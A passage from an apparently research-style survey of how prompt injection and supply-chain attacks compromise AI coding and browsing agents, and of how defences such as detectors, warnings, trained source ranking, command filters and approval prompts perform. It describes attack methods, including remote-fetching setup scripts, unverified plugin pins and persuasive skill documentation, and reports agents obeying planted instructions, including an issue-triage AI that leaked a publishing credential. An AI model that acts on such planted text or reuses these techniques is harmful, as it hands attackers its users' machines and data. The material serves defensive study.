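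Part of this failure may come from how Yu and colleagues estimated the directions. They compared instructions with data for tool output, trusted with untrusted memory for memory, and successful with failed attacks for Slack. These directions may capture different things, regardless of the source. However, directions for Slack and a simulated office workspace did not transfer well between the two either, even though both were based on successful and failed attacks, so the estimation method is probably not the whole explanation.

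The results are evidence against assuming that an edit tuned on one source will protect the others. Other kinds of defence may not have this limitation. A detector only needs to read the signal, which was readable across all three sources in the small test, and a check on the agent's commands doesn't use these activations at all. The results also don't establish that the models normally use the edited direction when deciding what to do.

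Even within a single source, the edit did not reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to it on Llama, which was 27.4% with the edit and 26.3% without it. Yu and colleagues did not compare injected sentences with injected commands, so it is unknown whether a direction estimated from one form would work on the other, even on the same surface.

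## Code that runs without the model reading it as an instruction

Editing a model's activations, as Yu and colleagues did, adding role labels, and training a model to distrust instructions in documents can only change how the model responds to text it reads. These measures may do nothing against attacks carried in code, such as LivePI's repository attacks, because the model may never read the harmful code. Two disclosures from 2026 describe similar weaknesses in widely used coding agents. The model had to choose to run something in one case but had no part in the failure in the other.

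### A repository that looked clean

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a demonstration they carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. A developer downloaded an unfamiliar project and asked the agent to get it running. The agent followed the setup notes, met an error, and ran the command given in the error message as the fix. That command started a script in the project, which fetched another command from a source the attacker controlled and ran it. This gave the attacker remote control of the computer with all the developer's permissions.

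The fetched command was never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file there, so comparing two versions of the project would show no difference. But the script that fetched it was in the repository for anyone to read. A script that runs whatever an outside server sends back is suspicious regardless of the reply. A scanner could look for that behaviour, though it would raise false alarms because some legitimate installers work the same way. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack.

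The model saw the setup notes and the error message, and it could have opened the script before running it. The model could not have seen the final command without fetching it separately, and even then the attacker could have sent a harmless reply to the first request and a harmful one to the second. The developer could have read the same files, but the terminal displayed only two routine status messages. Asking the developer to approve the setup command probably would not have helped much, because the command looked ordinary.

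Hall and Engelbrecht report no reply from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will actually run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. Showing the script is easy, but showing what it will fetch is much harder unless the harness saves the exact content it displayed and runs only that. They describe a single demonstration and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the agent would have inspected the script first and stopped.

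Some flaws depend even less on the model. Coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a newly opened project, and Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a downloaded repository could run code outside any sandbox after one keypress at that prompt. On servers that build and test software automatically, the code could run without a keypress. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight flaws involving the settings of Git, which most software projects use to track versions of their code. These flaws could let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no fix when the article came out.

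### Plugins that could change after review

A plugin is a downloadable add-on for an agent. In August 2026, several companies published a shared standard that lets a plugin combine skills with MCP servers, which give the model extra tools (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). Agents find plugins through marketplaces, which list where to download each one.

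A plugin's owner could change the code after a marketplace has reviewed it. To guard against this, the marketplace can pin the plugin to the reviewed version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from a snapshot of the code and its history. If anyone alters a file, the new snapshot has a different hash.

*Plugin4Shell*, which the security company Air Security (AIR) published in September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, while the agent still recorded the reviewed version as installed. The new code ran with the user's permissions, without the user having to click anything.

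The harness fetched and installed the plugin without involving the model, so the model had nothing to evaluate. The agent would report a normal installation even if the marketplace was honest, the review thorough and the recorded hash correct. A careful user would still have had to examine the installed files independently to notice the switch.

The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which could come from a stolen account or from taking over a project that had changed hands. This makes the flaw narrower than AIR's headline about millions of affected agents might suggest. But gaining that control is plausible, since AIR found in earlier research that outsiders could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents by its count.

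AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Their responses varied, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found when it compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Response | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed this on 12 August | A changelog entry that names the new check |
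| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Documentation saying that later changes to a repository cannot affect a pinned plugin |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the tool for most users |

AIR sells products that it says were unaffected, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI support the central claim. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks which version it has after the download and stops if that differs from the pinned version. A marketplace can't fully do this for the agent, because the error happens on the user's computer after the marketplace has supplied the correct hash.

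### Skills that combine text and code

*SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies mixed attacks, in which a skill's plain-language documentation presents a bundled script as part of the normal work, and the script does the harm when the agent runs it.

Jia and colleagues first tested malicious skills collected from public sources on four agents. Only a small fraction of the harmful instructions worked. The agents refused some of the others and ignored the rest, often because the instruction had little to do with the skill's normal use. They then built an automated system that revised a skill after each failure, and its attacks succeeded substantially more often than simple injections or earlier handmade ones. The system rewrote only the documentation and left the harmful script unchanged, so any gain from the revisions came from language, even though the script caused the harm.

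Unlike with Plugin4Shell, a better model could help here by rejecting the documentation's request or reading the script before running it, since the package contains both the documentation and the script. The OpenClaw experiments in *Your Agent, Their Asset* showed that agents often run scripts without reading them first. The user could also read both parts before installation, but would have to work out what they do together.

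Jia and colleagues note that the official documentation for skills advises careful review before use, which leaves most of the checking to the user. Scanners can help detect openly harmful commands and known ways of stealing data. They are weaker when the harm is clear only from the documentation, script and circumstances together. Natural-sounding documentation can also mislead a scanner that uses a language model. Red Hat (2026), in its advice on securing Claude Code plugins, says skill text is the only part of a plugin with no automated defence.

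### Injection or a supply-chain attack?

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim's software depends on, such as a package or an update. Programmers dealt with these attacks long before they had agents, so it is reasonable to ask whether the cases above are new.

Hall and Engelbrecht call their demonstration indirect prompt injection. The label arguably fits because a third party wrote text for the agent to read, and the text led it to act against its user's interests. If the error message had not recommended a command, the agent might have stopped and asked for help. The attack also exploits coding agents' habit of reading an error and applying the suggested fix without waiting for the user. A person doing the same job might have become curious about the script.

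But the notes in the demonstration accurately described how to set up the project, and following them was the obvious way to get it running, as the user had asked. A person who followed them by hand would have run the same script, with the same harm. The attack worked without the model mistaking a stranger's instructions for the user's, the confusion that distinguishes prompt injection from other attacks. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a project's files would stop the attack but also leave the agent unable to install most software.

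Press reports show how the label can mislead. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes indirect prompts hidden in the repository, then explains that the repository contained no malicious instructions. The machine-written summary of *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also mentions hidden prompts. The notes and the error message were in plain view. A reader who took these descriptions literally might look for a better detector of hidden instructions, but it would have found nothing.

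Plugin4Shell is easier to classify because the attack works without any persuasive text, and the vendors that fixed it added a version check without changing a model. AIR correctly calls it a supply-chain vulnerability. AIR also calls it the first in the AI agent ecosystem, which is true only under a narrow definition, given AIR's own earlier work on hijacked skills.

An attack can also be both a supply-chain attack and an injection, because the first term describes how the harmful content arrives and the second describes how it takes effect. A plugin can contain skills, so an attacker using Plugin4Shell could have replaced harmless skill text with malicious instructions, which the model would then have read and perhaps obeyed. Red Hat describes malicious text in a trusted skill as prompt injection "delivered through the supply chain", which seems the best description. By the same reasoning,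 using Plugin4Shell to swap code is only a supply-chain attack. The 0DIN demonstration is also mainly a supply-chain attack, with an agent doing the installation, although it was easier because the agent readily followed an error message.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that began with a language-based injection and ended with a compromised package. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report. An AI system that sorted the reports obeyed it, and the attacker obtained the credential used to publish Cline. For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also received OpenClaw without having agreed to it, and there were about 4,000 downloads. Resistance to injection in these developers' own agents would not have protected them, because the package reached them through an ordinary install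 or update.

Agents change the supply-chain problem in one respect. Tencent (2026) points out that a coding agent given a vague request will choose which outside packages to use, pick their versions and install them. A developer used to make those choices and had a chance to notice an unfamiliar name. An agent can make many of them during one task.

The label also affects what happens after someone reports a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* observes that ordinary software bugs receive public identifiers, patches and disclosure timetables, whereas prompt injection falls into a grey area with only partial remedies. Calling the 0DIN attack a prompt injection could therefore make it seem less fixable than it is. However, labelling a flaw an ordinary bug does not guarantee full disclosure. Plugin4Shell was an ordinary bug with a simple fix, yet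 Digital Matters found no public identifier for it, and one of the two vendors that fixed it did not tell users why they should update.

### What established practice would have prevented

Verifying versions is the direct remedy for Plugin4Shell. It ensures that the user gets the code that someone reviewed, but it can't make up for a poor review. A malicious skill that passed inspection would still have a valid hash. Verification also wouldn't have stopped the 0DIN attack, where every file in the repository could match its recorded version while the harmful command came from elsewhere. Red Hat describes the same gap for plugins that rely on an MCP server run by someone else. The server's owner can change what it returns without changing the plugin, so there is nothing new to review.

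Restricting install scripts addresses a different risk: many package managers let a package run its own code during installation. Some can turn this off, which would stop harmful code in an install script. It might not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the harmful script ran in a separate setup step after the packages were installed. It would also miss LivePI's poisoned toolkit, whose code runs when another program imports it. A broader rule would require approval before the agent runs any script from an unfamiliar project. This is useful only if the person approving sees the script as well as the command that starts it.

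Isolating setup is the only one of these practices that doesn't require anyone to recognise the harmful code beforehand. If the agent had set up the 0DIN project in a sandbox without the developer's files and keys, the attacker would have gained control of a nearly empty environment. Blocking connections to unknown servers could have prevented the fetch, although setup usually needs some network access to download packages. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) recommends both measures, along with giving the agent as few permissions as possible.

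A sandbox only restricts code that runs inside it. Willison describes running the code an agent executes in a sandbox while the agent itself stays outside. This suits the 0DIN case, where the agent ran the harmful script as a command. A malicious plugin, though, might run alongside the agent, outside the sandbox and with the user's permissions. OpenAI's release notes for Codex 0.147.0, reproduced by NewReleases, list stronger isolation for plugins.

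Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* combines several of these practices for projects that use Claude Code or Codex. It pins tool versions, starts the agent in a clean environment and warns the user when a command would bypass the sandbox. Such a setup takes effort to install and maintain, and a developer who only wants to try out a stranger's project may well skip it, even though that is when they know least about the code.

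## Defences that examine text before the model acts on it

A sandbox limits what harmful code can do once it runs. Other defences act earlier, while the agent is still reading. They look for planted instructions in outside text, mark that text as untrusted, or train the model to give it less weight. They work only if the attack appears in the model's input, so they cannot stop harmful code that the model never reads.

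### How each defence works

A text classifier is a small model trained to separate injected text from harmless text. The harness sends each page, file or tool result to the classifier before the agent reads it, and blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards from Meta, includes one such classifier, Prompt Guard 2. It accepts only text, so it needs a text version of anything the agent receives as an image.

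A general-purpose language model can also detect injections. PromptArmor uses an ordinary chat model to check whether the agent's input contains one. Such a model can draw on more information about software and websites than a small classifier can, and some can process screenshots, but every check requires another model call.

A warning is a standing instruction that the developer adds to the system prompt. It tells the agent that pages and files may contain malicious instructions and that it should keep to the user's task, but it doesn't change the outside text. Delimiters are markers that the harness puts before and after each piece of outside text to show the model where that text begins and ends.

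Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the user's request above anything in a document. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama models trained this way. Each training example contains an instruction planted in the data, a preferred answer that does the user's task, and a rejected answer that follows the planted instruction.

Classifiers and detector models examine what a text contains, so the form of an injection can affect whether they catch it. Warnings, delimiters and priority training depend more on where the text came from, and in principle they treat a planted sentence and a planted command alike. These defences fail when the harness mislabels the source, as OpenClaw did with group messages, or when the source has real authority, as rule files and skills do.

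### Why a setup step gives a detector little to find

A detector can use only features that are more common in injected text than in harmless text. A request to disregard earlier instructions is such a feature, since few ordinary documents contain one. A harmful step in an installation guide has no such feature. Like the steps around it, it tells the reader to install or run something, names a package and perhaps gives a command. Whether it is harmful often depends on facts outside the text, such as who controls the package or whether the user wanted the step. The same line can be good advice in one guide and an attack in another, and a classifier that reads only that line must score both the same.

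Lowering the threshold would catch more of these steps but also flag more harmless ones. Agents read so much that even rare false alarms add up. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and its errors are independent. An agent that reads 200 results during a task will then meet at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Liao and colleagues tried two detection tools on 50 high-risk RedTeamCUA cases, where attacks had succeeded most often across agents. They ran PromptArmor with three models. The page text was an accessibility tree, a structured description of the page like those used by screen readers. The table gives the percentage of injected pages that each detector flagged.

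| Detector | From the page text | From a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall (Prompt Guard 2) | 0 | Not tested |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 8 | 30 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 28 | 2 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 10 | 10 |

LlamaFirewall's score is surprising because the injections were not subtle. Each opened with an emphatic demand for attention and presented an extra step as required before the user's task. Liao and colleagues think a small classifier trained on explicit attempts to override a model is not equipped to detect injections that blend into technical advice. Both defences had done well on AgentDojo, an older benchmark with simulated tools.

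PromptArmor's best result was 30%, or 15 of 50 pages, so its true rate on similar pages could be from about 19% to 44%. GPT-4o did much better with screenshots and GPT-4.1 with text, for no obvious reason. Liao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for any of these detectors, so it is unclear whether even the best one would be usable.

Attack success also depends on how the agent receives a page. When Liao and colleagues gave agents a text description of the page as well as a screenshot, attack success fell from 66.2% to 54.2% for GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 16.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They think text makes an injection easier for the model to recognise. But the Claude agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 66.7% instead of 77.2%.

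*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors can fail in the opposite way. It tested them on paper reviews, CV screening, email summaries and code reviews, with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The injected text impersonated someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the attacks, but it also flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, depending on the task. Two other detectors flagged every document, and two flagged none. PIShield was the best compromise. It raised no false alarms but missed 13% of attacks in code reviews and 85% in emails.

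The classifier that flagged nothing on RedTeamCUA's pages flagged most long documents, with or without an attack. Its score seems to depend heavily on the kind of document, which makes it hard to choose one threshold for an agent that reads many kinds. The models in LongPIBench processed one document at a time and had no tools, so the exact rates may not apply to agents.

OpenAI's Operator has its own injection check, which did better than either tool. Liao and colleagues ran the same 50 cases from the start of the task. The check stopped Operator in 30 of them, and a separate request for the user's approval stopped it in three more. Five attacks succeeded, compared with 21 when the agent continued despite them. These counts assume that a user who sees the alert will stop the agent, and Liao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

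### How far warnings and delimiters help

The *INFUSE* researchers compared several defences on a high-risk subset of their command-line tests, with 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They used five small or inexpensive models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The mean attack success rates were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Change (points) |
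|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | |
| Repeated warning | 14.3 | −43.9 |
| Delimiters | 25.7 | −32.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9 | −16.3 |
| Chat-safety classifier, Qwen Guard | 43.8 | −14.4 |
| Chat-safety classifier, Llama Guard | 44.0 | −14.2 |

The undefended rate is about three times the benchmark's overall average of 19.6%, so the two largest reductions could not occur on the full set of attacks.

For the warning, the researchers put the user's task in brackets and told the agent to follow only the bracketed text. They repeated the rule after every command's output. In one run with this warning, GPT-4o-mini was measuring disk usage when it read a directory listing that contained an instruction to add a new administrator account first. It ignored the instruction and went on measuring.

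The delimiters labelled each block with its kind of source, such as file content. The harness also added a warning after each block not to follow instructions from untrusted data. The 32.5-point drop therefore reflects the delimiters and the warning together, and the delimiters alone might achieve much less.

Paraphrasing is the defence most likely to treat language-based and code-based injection differently. The agent's own model rewrote each piece of outside text as neutral information, removing commands and instruction-like wording but copying code blocks and file paths exactly. If it worked perfectly, it would remove a planted sentence but leave a planted command in a code block intact. In practice it was unreliable, and attack success rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

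Developers normally use the two chat-safety classifiers to spot harmful content in conversations, but *INFUSE* used them to judge whether a file or command output contained text meant to override the agent's instructions. When a classifier flagged the text, the harness replaced it with a placeholder. The poor results are a reason not to rely on a chat filter for this job, but they are weak evidence of how classifiers trained on injections would perform.

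The comparison between defences is slightly uneven because, for four of the five models, the researchers tested the warning, the delimiters and the paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks. In the full benchmark, attacks succeeded less often on the three omitted tasks than on the other seven. Leaving those tasks out probably made these defences look a little worse, so it does not explain the warning's lead.

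The effect on useful work varied between models. With the repeated warning, the share of users' tasks completed rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because these models no longer used steps on the attacker's request. The share fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. Developers would have to test a warning on their own model and kind of task before relying on it.

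### Why the studies disagree about warnings

Liao and colleagues also tried adding a single warning to the system prompt, and concluded that it was not enough. On the 50 high-risk cases, the warning reduced attack success from 100% to around 50% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 94% to around 50% for Operator without its checks.

The warning cut attack success by similar amounts in both tests, roughly 44 to 50 percentage points in RedTeamCUA and 44 in INFUSE. But it stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in RedTeamCUA, compared with about three-quarters in INFUSE.

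Part of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers counted. RedTeamCUA's usual rule counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in three runs, while INFUSE uses a single run. If every warned run had the same independent chance of success $p$, then

$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.5$$

gives a $p$ of about 21%, not far from INFUSE's 14.3%. Real runs of the same case tend to agree with each other, so the true single-run rate would be somewhere between 21% and 50%.

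The wording of the warnings probably matters as well. Liao and colleagues told the agent to follow whichever instruction fitted the user's original objective. But their injections are presented as a necessary step towards that objective, so an agent could obey the attacker while believing it was following the warning. INFUSE's warning was to ignore every instruction in the outside text, which left less room for this mistake.

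That stricter rule would be hard to use in RedTeamCUA, where the user asks the agent to find advice on a page and carry it out. An agent that ignored all instructions on the page would resist the attack but also fail the task. A warning is most useful when the agent needs only information from what it reads, and least useful when the user has told it to follow a document.

Repeating the warning may also have helped, since in INFUSE a reminder came directly after each injection. However, Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from repeating the user's instruction after the document, which is a similar measure. On their long documents, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 98% of the time both without a defence and with a warning, and 96% of the time with either the repeated instruction or delimiters. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, but impersonating an authority also worked on newer models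 without added defences, with average success rates of 61% on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B.

To find out which explanation matters most, an experimenter could test both warnings against both sets of attacks, with the same models and number of runs. The experiment would also have to record how many of the users' tasks the agents finished, because Liao and colleagues did not report whether their warning reduced that number.

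### Training a model to rank its sources

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign still attempted the attacker's goal in 52% of RedTeamCUA's 50 high-risk cases, and achieved it in 32%. It completed only 68% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Liao and colleagues did not run the original Llama model on the same cases, so these figures don't show whether the training helped. The low score on ordinary tasks could come from Llama's general weakness at using a computer.

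*INFUSE* includes the missing comparison. On 400 combinations of tasks and attacks, the training cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Training therefore helps in a command-line setting, and the 52% attempt rate in RedTeamCUA is probably due as much to unusually effective attacks as to a failure of the method.

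The protection seems to weaken in long documents. In *LongPIBench*, attacks on the smaller SecAlign model succeeded every time in paper reviews and CV screening, 71% of the time in code reviews and 40% in email summaries. The average was 78%, compared with 0% to 1% on three older benchmarks with short inputs. Some of this difference may come from the attack rather than the length. Liu and colleagues say the comparison uses the same attack, but their averages for long documents are identical to their results for the impersonation attack, which the older benchmarks do not normally use. When they varied the amount of harmless text in a separate test, they did find an effect of length.

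### Results for sentences and commands

Neither RedTeamCUA nor INFUSE reports separate results for sentences and commands under the added defences. Liao and colleagues' breakdown by form covers only agents without those defences. It is therefore unknown whether the 15 pages that PromptArmor caught contained mostly commands, or whether a warning stops sentences more often than commands. Fifty cases would also be too few to settle this. With 25 of each form, a detector's two success rates would have to differ by about 25 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

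INFUSE's released run records list the attack and defence used in each run, so someone could sort the 20 attacks by form and recalculate the results. But the attacks also differ in their goals, so a gap between the forms would only be suggestive.

Operator's built-in checks come closest to a proper test, because Liao and colleagues reported Operator's results for each form of injection, with and without the checks. Averaged over the three sites and both kinds of user instruction, the checks cut the success rate from 31.8% to 7.4% for code-based injections and from 30.6% to 7.9% for language-based ones. These are reductions of 77% and 74%, so the checks worked about equally well on both.

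This is limited evidence against the idea that a text defence that works on one form of injection will often miss the other. Both versions of a RedTeamCUA attack contain the same persuasive sentences, which Operator may have recognised, and some of the benefit came from asking the user to approve actions. A command with no persuasive text around it would be a harder test for a text detector.

### A public competition

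RedTeamCUA and INFUSE used attacks that the researchers had written in advance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected the attacks for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* from 464 people who competed for $40,000 in prizes. The competitors made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of the attack.

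The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include many exploratory attempts, and Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all of them. Agents also took the harmful action more often than the competitors succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply did not meet the competition's other conditions.

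Agents that called tools such as email or shopping services were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by computer-use agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. The order varied by model. Opus 4.5 failed more often in computer use (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in computer use was 16.2%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may resemble the data used in safety training.

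Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most effective strategy overall, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a passage can override its label. Imitating the syntax and delimiters of a prompt was also among the best strategies against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. INFUSE was tested against attacks that did not adapt to its delimiters, so a determined attacker might do considerably better than 25.7%.

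Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A defence tested only with attacks that work on weak models may therefore look much stronger than it is.

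In the rerun, one of the three strategies that transferred best, at around 30%, was to supply the complete text of the harmful tool call, which suggests that written-out calls remain useful to attackers against recent models. Imitating the model's reasoning transferred 27% of the time, but the two groups of attacks had different authors and goals, so the small gap doesn't show that one form is better.

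### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. Anthropic's results for early 2026 give the clearest breakdown by setting. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with and without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds around the model. It combines figures from VentureBeat and a summary called *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The computer-use figures are for models with extended thinking on.

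| Model | Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 12.0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | 55.4 | 4.1 |
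| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | 0.4 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.7 | 0 |

For Opus 4.6, the safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by about nine-tenths in the browser but only about a quarter in computer use. The tests differ too much to show that browsers are easier to protect. In an earlier browser test, for instance, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, which would produce far higher success rates than a single attempt. The contrast is still a reason not to assume that a result from one setting applies to another.

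Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection had improved in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate for attacks in similar scenarios could still be 2% or 3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

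The available OpenAI figures do not separate the settings. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October update gave a robustness of 97.13% against indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, a failure rate of about 2.9%. Near-perfect resistance to direct injection is evidently a poor guide to how well a model resists indirect injection.

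The rates above describe slightly older models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones, with cards dated November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card for the models in its title, and OpenAI's is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

A low rate in coding is also not evidence of resistance to code-based injection, because "coding" describes the agent's job. An attacker can plant an ordinary sentence in a code repository or a shell command in an email. Opus 4.6's perfect coding result comes from one constrained environment, and half of RedTeamCUA's high-risk attacks succeeded against the same model.

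## Defences that check or confine commands

A planted instruction that gets past a text classifier or a warning can delete a file or send one out only if the agent acts on it. The harness carries out the agent's actions, so developers can have it check a tool call before running it, and can limit in advance what the call can reach. These defences don't have to recognise an attack in the text the agent has read, which is a large advantage because detectors often miss attacks.

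### Command filters

A command filter decides whether a proposed shell command may run. A blocklist filter stops commands that match known dangerous patterns and allows everything else. An allowlist filter allows only listed commands, and either stops the rest or asks the user about them. An allowlist is better at stopping dangers its developer did not foresee, but it interrupts more ordinary work. A broad entry can also permit more than the user meant, because the same program may be harmless in one command and destructive in another.

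Many filters look for patterns in the raw text of a command. This is a weak defence because the shell interprets the text by its own grammar and replaces parts of it before running the result. A filter can therefore approve one command while the shell runs a different one. Adding patterns helps little, since they all apply to the text before the shell has changed it.

A sound filter has to parse a command as the shell does and judge the command that will actually run. If the outcome depends on something it can't know in advance, the filter should ask the user or refuse. *GuardFall*, Adversa AI's June survey (Ben Simon, 2026), found that 10 of 11 open-source agents left the path from the agent to the shell exploitable, though some of the ten had no filter or relied on a sandbox that users could switch off.

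Even perfect parsing reveals only which program will start and with what settings. If the program is an installer or a project script, the filter can't determine what it will do.

Code-based injection may work better than language-based injection against agents with weak command filters. The attacker chooses the exact characters that reach the filter and could choose them to get past it, whereas in a language-based injection the model writes the command, probably in its most ordinary form. RedTeamCUA and II-Bench did not test this.

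### Asking the user

The harness can also ask the user whether to allow an action. OpenAI's Operator asks before an action it considers critical and when a separate check detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the injection check fired, or if Operator asked for approval while pursuing the attacker's goal. Requests for approval during the user's own task did not count. By this measure, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.9% when the researchers had the user approve everything.

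About three-quarters of the protection therefore depends on how the user answers. As a rough guide, if users heed a share $q$ of the warnings, the success rate will be about

$$7.6 + (1 - q)(30.9 - 7.6)$$

per cent. A user who heeds half of them would face a rate of about 19%.

The two figures also combine both kinds of request. In the smaller test of 50 high-risk cases, the requests stopped 33 attacks, 30 of which triggered the injection check. Some of those 30 might otherwise have led to an ordinary request later, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary requests would work alone. It suggests that much of Operator's advantage comes from warning the user that something looks wrong, which is more useful than asking whether to continue.

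Users who repeatedly click "approve" may also pay less attention to what they are approving, a problem Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in its documentation for Claude Code. A request also has to contain enough information for the user to answer sensibly. The developer in the 0DIN demonstration would have seen only an ordinary setup command.

### Policies that interrupt rarely

A policy check is meant to reserve human review for the tool calls that matter. Zhao and colleagues built one for OpenClaw and tested it on the LivePI attacks. The first layer scans incoming text for phrases typical of injections. The second examines each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

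The second layer checks the call's arguments, the warnings from the first layer, and whether the agent has already read something sensitive. If it has, a later call that could move data needs review, even if the same call would have been allowed earlier. The policy evaluates each rule separately and applies the strictest result. After too many blocked calls in a session, it blocks all further calls.

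Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for the test environment, covering cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, sharing with outside destinations and system configuration. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped all 169 attacks, whereas 27.2% had succeeded without it. On 123 harmless tasks, the policy sent eight of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked another, so it interrupted 1.00% of calls and at most nine tasks.

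These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. Several of the custom rules closely match the attackers' goals in LivePI, and Zhao and colleagues say they tailored the defence to the benchmark. They tested it with only one model. An attack sent to review also counted as stopped, which holds only if the reviewer rejects it. The interruption rate was low partly because many of the harmless tasks used tools that the custom rules did not cover. An agent that manages a company's email all day would trigger the email rule far more often.

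The 169 attacks included the four in which a repository contained the harmful code. A gate on tool calls can't monitor what that code does once it is running, so it must have stopped these attacks at a command that fetched, installed or imported the code. This works if the policy treats running code from unknown authors as risky in itself. Developers who frequently install packages might find such a rule too restrictive.

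### Permissions that fit the task

Zhao and colleagues wrote one set of rules for everything the agent might do. A stricter approach follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the permissions its current job requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to each of an agent's tasks. The system has rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written or altered.

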